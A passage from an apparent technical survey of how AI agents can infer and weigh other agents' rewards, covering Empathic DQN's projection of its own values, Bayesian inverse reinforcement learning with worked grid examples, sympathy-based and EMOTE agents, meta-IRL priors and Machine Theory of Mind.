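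A weakness of the formula is that it gives an action credit for improving the other agent's position immediately, but not for making it possible to help later. This happens because both parts of the target use the ordinary network, which estimates what the robot could get by acting selfishly from then on.

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) later found a failure of this kind when they tested Empathic DQN in small grids. A robot on its way to a goal could smash a vat to free a person trapped inside. The robot could get stuck in a vat itself, so it could learn how bad that was. It rescued people whose vats were close to its shortest route but did poorly when a rescue required a detour.

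Tong and colleagues concluded that the program's empathy was not strong enough. The training target suggests a more specific explanation, which is that every step of a detour lowers the robot's own reward, while the trapped person's position looks just as bad until the vat breaks. If that is the cause, lowering the selfishness weight might not solve the problem, because while the robot is far from the vat, there is no benefit to the person for the weight to act on.

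### A robot and a cat

Bussmann and colleagues tested Empathic DQN in two gridworlds. In the first, a robot shared a room with a cat that moved at random. The robot saw the five-by-five square of cells around it and earned a reward of 1 for each step it kept working. When the two collided, whichever had been above or to the right hurt the other. The episode ended if the cat hurt the robot, and otherwise lasted 500 steps. If the robot hurt the cat, the cat left the room and the robot carried on.

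They compared several selfishness weights with an ordinary DQN and with a DQN that lost 100 points for hurting the cat, running each method five times. The lower the selfishness weight, the less often the robot hurt the cat. Less selfish robots also learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps. One would expect this from the rules, since the cat was the only danger and a robot that got rid of it early was safe for the rest of the episode. With enough training, the less selfish robots still learned to survive without hurting the cat.

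The 100-point penalty also reduced the harm, so a designer who foresees a particular harm can use that simpler method. Empathic DQN is meant for harms that the designer hasn't foreseen. The test only partly supports that use, because the designers had already specified that the cat was an agent whose position mattered.

### Sharing the batteries

In the second gridworld, a robot and a human could collect nine batteries. The first battery that either of them collected was worth 1.0 to them, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. The human moved at random. Bussmann and colleagues measured how fairly the two shared the rewards with

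equality = 2 × (the smaller total reward) / (the sum of both totals),

which is 1 for an even split and 0 if one side gets everything. If the robot takes seven batteries and the human two, their totals are 4.9 and 1.9 and equality is 0.56. With five and four, the totals are 4.0 and 3.4 and equality is 0.92. Sharing also increases the combined reward, from 6.8 to 7.4, because an early battery is worth more than a late one.

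Robots with lower selfishness weights took fewer batteries. Equality was highest at a weight of 0.5, where the robot counts its own value and the human's equally. At 1.0 the robot took many of the batteries, and at 0.25 it got fewer than the human.

This result depends on the designers' decision to give the human the same reward as the robot. The robot would have behaved the same way if the human had no use for batteries, because its training didn't depend on what the human wanted. Leaving four of the nine batteries behind would then have reduced its reward by 1.4 without helping anyone.

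### Which rewards carry over?

Projection is most plausible for physical harm. A robot that has learned that falling from a height is dangerous could reasonably assume that it is also dangerous for most other agents with bodies. Bussmann and colleagues accept that projection works less well for many other rewards. Two people can disagree about whether a food is disgusting or delicious, and a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall, while a cat would get no reward from doing so.

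Projection can be wrong even about harm. A robot that avoids water because it would short-circuit would be wrong to rescue a fish from a pond. Projection also misses any reward that the observer lacks. A robot that never gets hungry would see no reason to leave food for a cat. Huntington's disease may be a human parallel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people with the disease have difficulty both feeling disgust and recognising it in other people's faces, although they still know what disgust is.

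Wrongly assuming that another agent shares its reward can also make a robot see a conflict where there isn't one. Suppose the animal at the fork has reward B. If the robot takes the charger and the animal takes the cushion, each gets 2. But a robot that assumes the animal shares its reward thinks they both want the charger. With a selfishness weight below 0.5, it takes the cushion and leaves the charger to the animal, and both get 0. A completely selfish robot would have taken the charger, and both would have been better off.

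Bussmann and colleagues suggest two remedies. The robot could receive more detailed information about its rewards, such as whether a reward belongs to a particular task or reflects physical harm, and project onto other agents only the kinds they are likely to share. The other agent could also signal when something has gone badly wrong for it. The first remedy still requires someone to decide which agents share which rewards, which is hardest for a new kind of agent. The second works only if the other agent can send a signal that the robot understands.

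Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call the assumption of shared values a key limitation of Empathic DQN and instead use IRL to infer the other agent's reward. In one of their test environments, a version of Pac-Man, the learner collects pellets while a ghost tries to kill it. A learner that assumed the ghost shared its rewards would conclude that the ghost values pellets.

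A looser form of projection assumes only that the other agent has something it values as much as the observer values its own favourite. In *EMOTE*, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice, but can understand another person's enjoyment of liquorice by imagining that it is chocolate. Their learner watches the other agent act, then looks for the smallest change to that agent's situation under which the learner would choose the same action. It uses its own value for the altered situation as its estimate for the other agent.

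A robot using EMOTE that saw the animal take the cushion might imagine a charger in the cushion's place and estimate that the cushion is worth 2 to the animal. This is right for an animal with reward B. But an animal with reward C takes the cushion just as often, so the robot would make the same estimate for it. Many rewards fit the behaviour, and EMOTE picks one by assuming that the animal cares as much as the robot does. The behaviour can't confirm that assumption.

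### What the designers supplied by hand

Bussmann and colleagues hand-coded how Empathic DQN locates the other agent, so the program didn't have to learn that the cat was an agent. They also hand-coded how it constructs the swapped state, including what the robot would see from the cat's position. The program made the swap even when the cat was outside the robot's field of view, which a real robot couldn't do. The algorithm also considers only the nearest other agent. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that object detection and a learned model of the world could eventually replace the hand-coded parts.

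Better perception wouldn't be enough, because changing places doesn't change what kind of agent the robot is. A robot that imagines itself in a cat's place still has wheels and a battery. Gordon distinguishes imagining oneself in another person's situation from imagining being that person in that situation. Empathic DQN does the first, although in the battery world the swap can capture something of the human's condition, because the state includes how many batteries each side has collected.

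The surrogate value also depends on the robot's experience. If the robot has never been in a position like the other agent's, its network has learned little about how good that position is, and the estimate may be badly wrong. Bussmann and colleagues suggest encouraging the robot to visit such positions. This is reasonable in a grid world, but visiting some positions, such as the bottom of a lift shaft, could damage a physical robot.

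The maximum in the formula is another source of error, because using it means assuming that the other agent will do the best it can from its position, as judged by the robot's own values. A robot underneath a dangerous neighbour would move out of the way, but the cat in the experiment might just as easily walk into the neighbour, so the surrogate could make the cat look safer than it was.

The random movement also limits what the experiments can show about projection. The cat had no reward, and the human's reward affected only the score, not its movement. The results show that a robot can act on the interests it attributes to others, but not whether those attributed interests would match the interests of an agent with its own aims. IRL could not have corrected the robot's guess either, because random behaviour looks the same whatever the reward. Bussmann and colleagues suggested using Empathic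 DQN as a prior for IRL, but that requires agents that act on their rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) has since tested projection with such agents.

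## How can that first guess be corrected by watching the other agent?

Bussmann and colleagues suggest combining projection with IRL in a single parenthesis of their 2019 paper on Empathic DQN. An agent that meets a new kind of agent could use Empathic DQN as its prior, so that projection supplies the first guess and IRL corrects it as the agent observes more. Later in the paper they add that the platinum rule, treating others as they want to be treated, might require such a combination, but they didn't build one.

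The parenthesis leaves the mechanism unspecified. Empathic DQN produces a single number for how good the other agent's position is, whereas a prior spreads probability over many possible rewards. Someone therefore has to decide how much probability to keep for rewards unlike the observer's own. The amount can be small but not zero, because if a robot gives reward A a probability of exactly 1, nothing the animal does can change that estimate.

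More recent work on projection doesn't fill this gap. The agents that Mohamed and colleagues trained in 2026 fit their reward model only to their own rewards, so they never correct it by watching another agent's choices.

### Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard way to combine a prior with observed behaviour. Suppose the observer has seen an agent take action a₁ in state s₁, action a₂ in state s₂ and so on. The posterior probability of a candidate reward R is then

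P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × π(a₁ | s₁, R) × π(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Here P(R) is the prior, and π(a | s, R) is the probability that an agent with reward R would take action *a* in state *s*, according to softmax choice. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities that sum to 1, the observer divides each candidate's result by the total for all candidates.

Suppose the robot is fairly confident in projection but keeps an open mind. It gives reward A, which is its own reward, a probability of 0.90. It gives B, under which the animal enjoys the cushion, 0.08, and C, under which the animal dislikes both places, 0.02. Then it sees the animal take the cushion. Multiplying each prior by the chance of that choice gives

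- A: 0.90 × 0.119 = 0.107
- B: 0.08 × 0.881 = 0.070
- C: 0.02 × 0.881 = 0.018

These add up to 0.195, so the posterior probability of A is 0.107 / 0.195, or 0.55. The next two visits go the same way:

| Cushion choices seen | A | B | C | Predicted chance that the next choice is the cushion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
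| 3 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.86 |

Three observations are enough to overturn a guess that the robot thought 90 percent likely. Each cushion choice divides the odds in favour of A by e², or about 7.4, and each charger choice multiplies them by the same amount. Even a robot that began with odds of a million to one in favour of A would think A less likely than not after seven cushion choices in a row. Starting from projection therefore does little lasting harm when the other agent's behaviour can show that projection is wrong.

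### What watching never corrects

The odds between B and C are still 4 to 1, exactly as they were at the start. The reason is clear from the formula for the odds:

P(B | choices) / P(C | choices) = P(B) / P(C) × P(choices | B) / P(choices | C).

B and C predict the same behaviour at the fork, so the last ratio is 1 whatever the animal does. In general, observations correct a prior only where the candidate rewards predict different behaviour. However long the observer watches situations like the fork, the relative probability of B and C stays at its prior value.

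This matters when the robot decides whether to bring the animal to the fork. A visit is worth 1.76 to an animal with reward B and −3.24 to one with reward C. If the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of B, a visit is worth 0.76 on average, so the robot should bring the animal. If the odds are even, a visit is worth −0.74 on average, so the robot should not. Two robots that started with these different odds could still disagree after watching the same million visits.

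The three visits raised the probability of C from 0.02 to 0.20, although they gave no evidence for C over B. Most of the robot's confidence that the animal would enjoy the fork came from A, and when A became less likely, part of its probability went to C. An observer that finds its projection wrong about an agent's preferences should therefore also become less sure that the agent likes the situation at all.

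Opening the door could change the odds of B over C if being outside is worth 0 to the animal. If the animal stayed, the odds would rise from 4:1 to about 67:1. If it left, C would become about twice as likely as B.

The result depends on keeping the denominator of the softmax, which varies with the reward. Ramachandran and Amir's final expression for the posterior treats this denominator as a constant. Taken literally, their expression would multiply the odds of B against C by e⁵, or about 148, every time the animal took the cushion, only because B assigns higher numbers to both places. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the denominator, which removes this false evidence.

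### Every prior contains a guess about the zero point

The robot's assumed odds are easy to see with only three candidates, but harder to spot in the continuous priors that most Bayesian IRL uses. Ramachandran and Amir suggest several such priors. A uniform prior treats all rewards within some range as equally likely. A Gaussian or Laplace prior, peaking at zero, suits problems where most states hardly matter. A beta prior suits problems with a few valuable goals, because it favours rewards near the two ends of the range.

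A prior centred on zero sounds neutral, but it isn't neutral about welfare. Suppose the robot uses a separate Gaussian prior for each place at the fork, with the same width for both. A long record of choices shows that the cushion is worth 2 more than the charger. The choices carry no information about the sum of the two rewards, and with these priors the difference carries none either. The expected sum therefore stays where the prior put it:

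| Centre of the prior (charger, cushion) | Estimate after unlimited visits (charger, cushion) |
|---|---|
| 0, 0: the "neutral" prior | −1, 1 |
| 2, 0: the robot's own reward | 0, 2, the same as reward B |
| −4, −4: the animal hates corridors | −5, −3, the same as reward C |

All three robots have seen the same behaviour and corrected the difference perfectly. The second robot started from projection and ended with reward B, but it has learned only that the animal prefers the cushion. It still assumes that the two places are, on average, as good for the animal as they are for the robot.

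The robot can at least keep track of how unsure it is. If each prior has a standard deviation of 3, the standard deviation of the average of the two rewards stays at 2.1, however long the robot watches. The second robot would then always assign a probability of about one in three to this average being negative.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses the width of the posterior in this way for large language models. It infers the objective behind a model's behaviour from preferences between pairs of outputs, starting from a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and treats a wide posterior as a sign that many rewards fit. This is a sensible check, but the example at the fork shows a weakness. Where behaviour carries no information about the reward, the posterior is exactly as wide as the prior. A researcher who chose a narrower prior would get a narrower posterior from the same data, and the objective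 would look less ambiguous than it is.

Methods that return a single reward also depend on a prior. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's original algorithm, given an optimal agent's complete policy, picks the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. Anyone who uses that algorithm therefore assumes this prior, even if they don't realize it.

### Choosing a better prior

A prior that reflects real knowledge can help a lot. Ramachandran and Amir showed this with simulated adventure games, in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards. Situations that differ in only one detail often have similar rewards. For example, whether a door is locked makes no difference once the agent has the treasure. They built this similarity into a prior borrowed from the physics of magnets, in which neighbouring states influence each other. This prior gave clearly more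 accurate reward estimates than the uniform and Gaussian priors.

They ended by asking whether background knowledge could supply more informative priors for particular problems. Own-reward projection is one possible way to do this, because the observer's own rewards are a kind of background knowledge, though how informative they are depends on the reward in question.

The prior can be more confident about some rewards than others. *Empathetic Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Senadeera, 2022), a plan for a doctoral thesis, separates rewards that both agents share, such as the pain of being harmed, from rewards specific to each agent's task. The learner would use its own values for the shared rewards, which Senadeera hoped would help it understand others faster. In Bayesian terms, the prior would be narrower for harm than for task rewards, where it would be wide.

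A narrow prior takes more evidence to overturn. This is often reasonable for harm, since a robot shouldn't have to watch a cat fall down the stairs several times before it infers that falling is bad for cats. But a mistaken prior also takes longer to correct. A robot with a narrow prior that water is dangerous to animals could keep taking fish out of it despite evidence that they are safe there.

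### How to compute the posterior, and what it costs

With three candidate rewards, the observer solves three planning problems, one per reward, and the rest is multiplication. But if each of 16 states could have any of ten rewards, there would be 10¹⁶ candidates. Ramachandran and Amir's program, PolicyWalk, therefore visits a sample of them:

1. Start with a random reward function and compute the best policy for it.
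2. Propose a slightly different reward function.
3. Check whether the current policy is still the best one. If not, update it, which usually takes only a few steps.
4. If the new reward has a higher posterior probability, move to it. If the probability is lower, move with a chance equal to the ratio of the two.
5. Record the current reward, return to step 2 and repeat many times.

In the long run, the program spends time at each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. It uses only the ratio of two rewards' probabilities at a time, so it never has to sum over all 10¹⁶ rewards. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the method estimated rewards and policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the number of states. Their proof assumes a uniform prior and small rewards, so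 it doesn't cover a prior built by projection, which isn't uniform.

An observer that only wants to choose a policy on the agent's behalf can plan with the average reward under the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for this average reward has the smallest expected loss. After three cushion choices, the average is −0.93 for the charger and 0.98 for the cushion, so a robot choosing for the animal should pick the cushion. However, no candidate animal has that reward, and the average doesn't show the one in five chance that the cushion is only the less unpleasant of the two places.

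Sampling remained too slow for large problems. Earlier programs had to solve a new planning problem again and again as the candidate reward changed. Bajgar and colleagues avoid this by estimating the values Q(s, a) first and then calculating the reward from them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ max Q(s′, a′) ].

Computing rewards from values takes one step, but the reverse requires solving the whole planning problem. The QVIRL program trains a neural network to produce an average and a spread for each value. It is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw images. With 20 demonstrations per game, it scored 19.7 in the Atari game *Pong* and 701 in *Space Invaders*, compared with 20.0 and 740 for a leading imitation method that gives no posterior.

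Bajgar and colleagues also tested whether the stated uncertainty was accurate, using 100 random grids of 64 squares each. The observer saw five demonstrations of five steps each. For every square, each program gave a range that should contain the true reward 90 percent of the time.

| Method | How often the range contained the true reward | Score of the resulting policy (random = 0, best = 100) |
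|---|---|---|
| Sampling (ValueWalk) | 89% | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 71 |
| An earlier fast method (AVRIL) | 52% | −22 |

AVRIL has a setting that controls how tightly it ties rewards to values. If the setting is too low, the posterior falls back to the prior, so the program can keep a wrong first guess even where the behaviour contradicts it. If it is too high, the posterior shrinks to a single estimate.

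QVIRL's good results come from a favourable test. The true rewards followed a Gaussian distribution, the same family as the prior, so the test doesn't show how well QVIRL would work with a misleading prior. The demonstrations also covered at most 25 of the 64 squares. For the rest, the observer has to rely mostly on its prior, although more demonstrations could change that.

### When the agent is still learning

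Ramachandran and Amir assume that the observed agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, without exploring, and that its policy stays the same over time. The second assumption allows the observer to multiply the probabilities of separate choices.

An animal that has never seen a charger may break both assumptions. Suppose it has reward B but inspects the charger on its first two visits out of curiosity. The robot then raises its probability for A from 0.90 to 0.998. The robot now has to see four cushion choices in a row before that probability falls below 0.5, compared with two if the animal had not explored. The exploratory visits happen to support the robot's projection, so it has no obvious reason to doubt what it has seen.

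*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies observers in this position. It gives guarantees for some methods when the agent's choices improve over time, and proves that other guarantees are impossible. A simpler precaution is to give less weight to an agent's first few choices in an unfamiliar place, but for a new kind of agent those may be the only choices the observer has seen.

### Sympathy-based agents

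No system described here carries out the 2019 proposal in full, but three of them come close in different ways. The sympathy-based agents that Senadeera and colleagues built in 2022 drop projection as a first guess and rely on IRL. While the learner trains, it also watches another agent that follows a fixed policy:

1. The program fits a value Q(s, a) for the other agent, so that softmax choice predicts its actions.
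2. It calculates rewards from those values and turns them into weights on a list of events, such as eating a pellet or opening a door.
3. It rescales the weights so that their absolute values add up to the same total as the learner's own.
4. It trains the learner on σ × (its own reward) + (1 − σ) × (the other agent's estimated reward), where σ is the selfishness weight.

Step 3 still involves a little projection, because it assumes that the other agent cares as much in total as the learner does. Even if IRL found reward C exactly, with −5 for the charger and −3 for the cushion, the robot would scale it down to −1.25 and −0.75, because its own rewards add up to only 2.

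The selfishness weight rises when an action would leave the other agent better off than the learner, and falls when it would leave the other agent worse off. In a small version of Pac-Man, the weight averaged 0.27 for actions that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for actions that got Pac-Man killed. The sympathetic Pac-Man harmed the ghost less often than a selfish one and also won more games. Senadeera and colleagues suspect that always keeping away from the ghost is easier to learn.

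The inferred rewards are less convincing than the behaviour. In two small gridworlds, each agent collected pellets of its own colour, and only the learner could open a door. In the first world, the door locked the other agent in, and in the second, it blocked access to one of that agent's pellets.

| Event | Estimated reward, other agent locked in | Estimated reward, one pellet locked away |
|---|---|---|
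| Door open | 10.8 | −2.3 |
| Other agent eats its pellet | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Learner eats its own pellet | −1.7 | −3.3 |
| Each step | −1.9 | −4.2 |

The other agent wanted pellets in both worlds, yet the estimated reward for an open door changed from strongly positive in the first to negative in the second. Part of the difference may be that the door was counted only at the moment it opened in the first world, but on every step it was open in the second. The learner opened the door in both worlds, but somewhat less often in the second.

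The ghost's estimated rewards are also odd. In the smallest Pac-Man maze, they were −290 for being harmed, 28 for killing Pac-Man and −257 for every step. With such a large penalty per step, the ghost would chase Pac-Man mainly to end the game, but a ghost that wanted to kill Pac-Man for its own sake could behave the same way. A learner that took the estimates at face value might conclude that the best way to help the ghost was to end the game quickly.

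### EMOTE

In EMOTE, Senadeera and colleagues again use the learner's own values, this time to choose among the rewards that fit the other agent's behavior. A neural network called the Imagination Network alters the other agent's situation until the learner would act as the other agent did, and the learner then assigns a value to the altered situation.

The Imagination Network learns by minimising

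(1 − δ) × (error in predicting the other agent's action) + δ × (size of the change to the situation).

The number δ, between 0 and 1, works much like the strength of a prior. At δ = 1 the network changes nothing, so the learner assumes, as Empathic DQN does, that the other agent values everything the way the learner does. Lowering δ gives the other agent's behaviour more weight. In one experiment, training kept δ at 1 until the network could reproduce situations accurately, and only then let the network adapt to the other agent's actions. Of these systems, this one comes closest to starting from projection and correcting it by observation.

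EMOTE still differs from a Bayesian update. In Bayesian IRL, the prior matters less as evidence accumulates, wherever behaviour is informative. After the warm-up, EMOTE keeps the same balance between the two terms however many actions the learner has seen. It also produces a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty. Senadeera and colleagues present this as an advantage because it gives IRL a unique answer, but the accuracy of that answer depends on the assumption that the two agents' goals correspond.

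The experiments compared EMOTE with a selfish learner, the earlier sympathy-based agent and a "hand-written swap". In the swap, the designers told the learner which of the other agent's pellets corresponded to each of its own. The figures are rates per game, and the two EMOTE figures are for two versions of the Imagination Network.

| What the learner did | Selfish | Sympathy-based | EMOTE | Hand-written swap |
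|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the door for a locked-in agent | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Opened the door to one locked-away pellet | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Harmed an agent that also wanted pellets | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 / 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Harmed an agent that only wanted to harm the learner | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.03 |

EMOTE was clearly more considerate than the sympathy-based agent in the second and third tests, though many of these figures have margins of error of 0.10 to 0.15. Its estimated rewards also stayed similar when the door's position changed. In the last test, where the two agents had different aims, EMOTE won more games than the sympathy-based agent but did no less harm. In another game, with two other agents, EMOTE took slightly fewer of their pellets than three standard IRL methods, but the differences were within the margins of error.

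The hand-written swap did the least harm in both tests that measured harm. Projection can work well when someone already knows how the other agent's goals correspond to the learner's, but nobody knows this for a new kind of agent. Senadeera and colleagues acknowledge that EMOTE may fail when the other agent has richer goals than the learner, or when their goals have little in common. If one agent collects objects and the other explores, there may be nothing suitable to swap.

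### Finding out whether something is an agent at all

The methods so far assume that the observer knows which things are agents. Suppose the robot instead watches a toy that rolls to the charger or the cushion at random, and applies the same three candidate rewards. Over 100 visits, one place will typically get about ten more visits than the other by chance. Each extra visit changes the odds on A by a factor of 7.4, so ten change them by a factor of nearly 500 million. The robot would become almost certain about preferences the toy doesn't have. Adding a candidate reward that is equal for both places would help, but it would not distinguish the toy from an indifferent animal.

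Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, try to solve this problem and infer what an agent is doing at the same time. They propose that something is probably an agent if the observer can use a modified version of itself to predict it. The observer sees only how the whole scene changes and needs no record of the other agent's actions.

The system begins as a copy of an agent that has already learned a different task. It copies three neural networks, which interpret the scene, predict what each action would lead to and estimate how good each situation is. At each step it works as follows:

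1. It interprets the scene as the supposed agent might see it.
2. It predicts the result of each action that agent could take.
3. It uses softmax choice to estimate how likely each action is.
4. It combines these into a prediction of the next scene and compares the prediction with what happens.

Training adjusts the networks to improve the predictions, with a penalty for moving their weights away from the original ones. This penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on the observer's own networks. The system therefore starts with its own perception, way of acting and values as its model of the other agent, and corrects all three by watching. A second penalty discourages it from spreading its prediction across several actions.

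Kuhn and colleagues tested the system on a 15-by-15 grid. The original agent had learned to collect three pieces of food, and the expert it watched had learned to go to the lower-left edge. A decoy wandered the grid at random. The system then had to play the expert's game using what it had learned by watching. Over five runs, it did far better than a random walk after 35 episodes and approached the expert's score. It had apparently learned to follow the expert and ignore the decoy, and had given up looking for food.

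The result is promising but narrow. The system could see the whole grid, there was only one decoy, and the observer and the expert had the same kind of networks. Kuhn and colleagues haven't tested how quickly performance falls when the two agents are built differently, which matters most for a new kind of agent. They compared the system with a random walk and with the expert, but not with the same system starting from random weights, so it is unclear how much of the success came from starting with itself as the model.

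The score measures how well the system imitates the expert, so it is also weak evidence about the expert's reward. An expert rewarded for being at the edge and one penalized for being anywhere else would take the same path, and the system would copy both equally well.

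## Can rewards learned from familiar agents serve for a new kind of agent?

An observer that has already studied other agents can use their rewards, instead of its own, as the starting point for a new kind of agent. Suppose a robot in an animal shelter has inferred how much four kinds of animal value being picked up, and its estimates are −4, −3, −5 and −4, with staying on the floor counted as 0. When a fifth kind arrives, the robot can reasonably expect it to dislike being picked up too, whatever the robot's own reward for being carried.

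### From four kinds to a fifth

A hierarchical model turns this expectation into a prior by treating each kind's reward as a random draw from a population of rewards. The observer estimates the population's centre and spread from the kinds it knows, then uses the estimated distribution as its prior for the next kind's reward.

In the example, the centre is the average, −4. The variance among the four kinds is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 0.67. Four kinds give only a rough estimate of the centre, so the forecast for a fifth has a larger variance, 0.67 × (1 + 1/4) = 0.83.

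Now suppose the fifth animal keeps climbing into the robot's arms. Taken alone, this behaviour suggests a reward of +2, with an error variance of 1. To combine the two estimates, the robot weights each by the inverse of its variance:

(−4 / 0.83 + 2 / 1) / (1 / 0.83 + 1 / 1) ≈ −1.3.

The robot still estimates that the animal dislikes being picked up, even though the new evidence lies 4.4 standard deviations from the forecast. A more sensible response would be to lower its probability that the animal belongs to the same population as the others.

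The robot can allow for this by reserving part of its prior for kinds of agent unlike any it has met. Suppose it reserves 5 percent, with a distribution centred on 0 and a variance of 25. An estimate of +2 is about 4,500 times as probable under this distribution as under the familiar population. The odds that the agent is of a new kind then rise from 1 to 19 to about 240 to 1, a probability of over 99 percent.

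| Prior for the fifth kind | Estimate after watching |
|---|---|
| Familiar population, spread treated as known | −1.3 |
| Familiar population, spread treated as uncertain | +1.3 |
| Spread treated as known, 5 percent in reserve | +1.9 |

Four values are weak evidence about a spread. If the robot accounts for this by using a standard vague prior for the spread, large surprises become more probable, and that alone changes the sign of the answer.

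Having a reserve matters more than its exact size. A reserve of 0.1 percent would still grow to 82 percent. The reserve also does little harm when the newcomer is ordinary. If the newcomer's behaviour had suggested −3, the 5 percent reserve would have shrunk to 1.5 percent. But the reserve hardly helps before the robot has seen anything, because it only changes the forecast from −4 to −3.8.

### Learning the population from demonstrations

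A real observer has to infer the population and the individual rewards together. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, showed how to do this. Each demonstration in their model comes from a task with its own reward, and the tasks can be different jobs or different agents with their own preferences. Their simplest program works as follows:

1. Draw a possible population of rewards, and a distribution for the rationality parameter β.
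2. Draw a reward and a β for each task from them.
3. Compute how probable these draws make the recorded demonstrations.
4. Repeat many times, giving each set of draws a weight proportional to that probability.

One test used 20 tasks with a single 50-step demonstration of each. The hierarchical method produced better policies than the demonstrators' own and than those from a method that assumed one reward for all tasks. Its advantage grew with the number of tasks, while the single-reward method slowly got worse. The test suited the hierarchical method because the true rewards also came from a hierarchical model.

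Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to rewards that a neural network computes from images. Meta-learning means training a program on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. In their version, the prior is the set of weights θ from which the network starts:

1. For a familiar task, take a few steps of maximum-entropy IRL on a few demonstrations. A single step gives adjusted weights φ = θ − α∇L(θ), where L measures how badly the reward predicts the demonstrations and α is the step size.
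2. Test the adjusted reward on other demonstrations of the same task.
3. Change θ so that the adjusted reward would have done better, and repeat with other tasks.

The starting weights θ act as a prior because a few small steps can't take the network far from them. In simple cases this is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on θ, but for deep networks the equivalence is only approximate.

Xu and colleagues tested the method in simulated homes, where an agent had to go somewhere or carry an object from one place to another. The program learned from 1,004 tasks, then received five demonstrations of each new task.

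| Method | Success in houses it had not seen |
|---|---|
| Copying the expert's actions | 9.4% |
| Reward learned from scratch | 76.5% |
| Start from a reward fitted to all familiar tasks at once | 73.3% |
| Start from the meta-learned prior | 82.6% |
| Meta-learned prior, before any demonstration of the new task | 25.3% |

Fitting one reward to all the familiar tasks gave a worse starting point than random weights. The meta-learned prior helped mainly by letting the observer learn more from five demonstrations. Without any demonstrations, as at a first meeting, the prior succeeded only a quarter of the time. In a second, simpler world, learning from scratch did as well as starting from the prior once there were 20 demonstrations.

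*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) describes PEMIRL, a program that can infer the reward for a new task from a single demonstration. One network condenses the demonstration into a context variable *m*, a short code for the task, and a second network computes the reward f(s, a, m). To make the reward depend on the code, training favours rewards that lead to behaviour from which the code can be inferred. Nobody has to label which demonstrations belong to the same task.

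When the environment stayed the same, PEMIRL did about as well as imitation methods that used the same kind of code. It did better than they did when Yu and colleagues changed the environment after the demonstration. In a maze whose barrier had moved to the other side, an agent trained on the inferred reward scored −9.0, close to the expert's −5.4, while the imitation policies scored about −29. When the front legs of a simulated ant were disabled, an agent trained on the inferred reward scored 153, while the expert scored 331 and every imitation policy scored below zero.

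These are impressive results from one demonstration, but the code had to encode little information. The maze tasks differed only in where the goal was, and the ant tasks only in whether to walk forwards or backwards.

### A new species in Machine Theory of Mind

Xu and colleagues assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, as do Yu and colleagues. Their most demanding tests involved familiar agents with new tasks rather than a new kind of agent, because the objects, the houses or the dynamics changed but the experts still wanted the same sorts of things.

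*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) came closer to testing a new kind of agent. Its program, ToMnet, learns to predict agents' behaviour from observations of many agents, without having to infer their rewards. One network summarises an agent's past episodes as a "character", another tracks what the agent is doing now, and a third predicts what it will do next. The trained weights act as a prior over agents, and the character as the posterior for one agent.

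In the first experiment, the agents chose among five moves with fixed probabilities. Rabinowitz and colleagues created several "species" of agent. In one, each agent nearly always made the same move, and in another, agents were much more erratic. The researchers trained each ToMnet on 1,000 agents of one species, then tested it on others. Its predictions were worse for a species it had not trained on.

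The exact Bayesian calculation, which ToMnet learned to approximate, shows why. After seeing one move, an observer whose experience is only with the consistent species gives the agent a 96 percent chance of repeating it. If the agent is from the erratic species, the correct figure is 25 percent, so that experience has made the observer overconfident.

Training on a mixture of species largely solved this problem, as long as the new agent belonged to one of them. In the same calculation, an observer that considers both species equally likely becomes 95 percent sure that an agent is erratic after seeing it make two different moves. But if the agent belongs to neither species, the observer will still assign it to one of them or to a blend.

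Later experiments used three more complicated species of agent. One was blind, one could see but had no memory, and one had both sight and memory. ToMnet learned from 120 agents and then predicted the behaviour of 120 new ones, inferring each one's species from its past behaviour. It also separated the sighted agents without memory into two groups that Rabinowitz and colleagues hadn't known about, one following walls to the left and the other to the right. However, the new agents all belonged to the same three species as the agents ToMnet had learned from.

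ToMnet also learned to predict the behavior of agents with false beliefs. When objects swapped places out of an agent's sight, ToMnet predicted that the agent would tend to head for the old location. A robot with this ability would be less likely to misread the preferences of an animal that hasn't noticed an open door.

### Where results stand in 2026

Recent methods make better use of related agents. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe every agent as a mixture of a few shared patterns of choice:

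log-odds of action *a* in state *s* for agent *i* = wᵢ₁φ₁(s, a) + wᵢ₂φ₂(s, a) + … , with one term for each of the k patterns.

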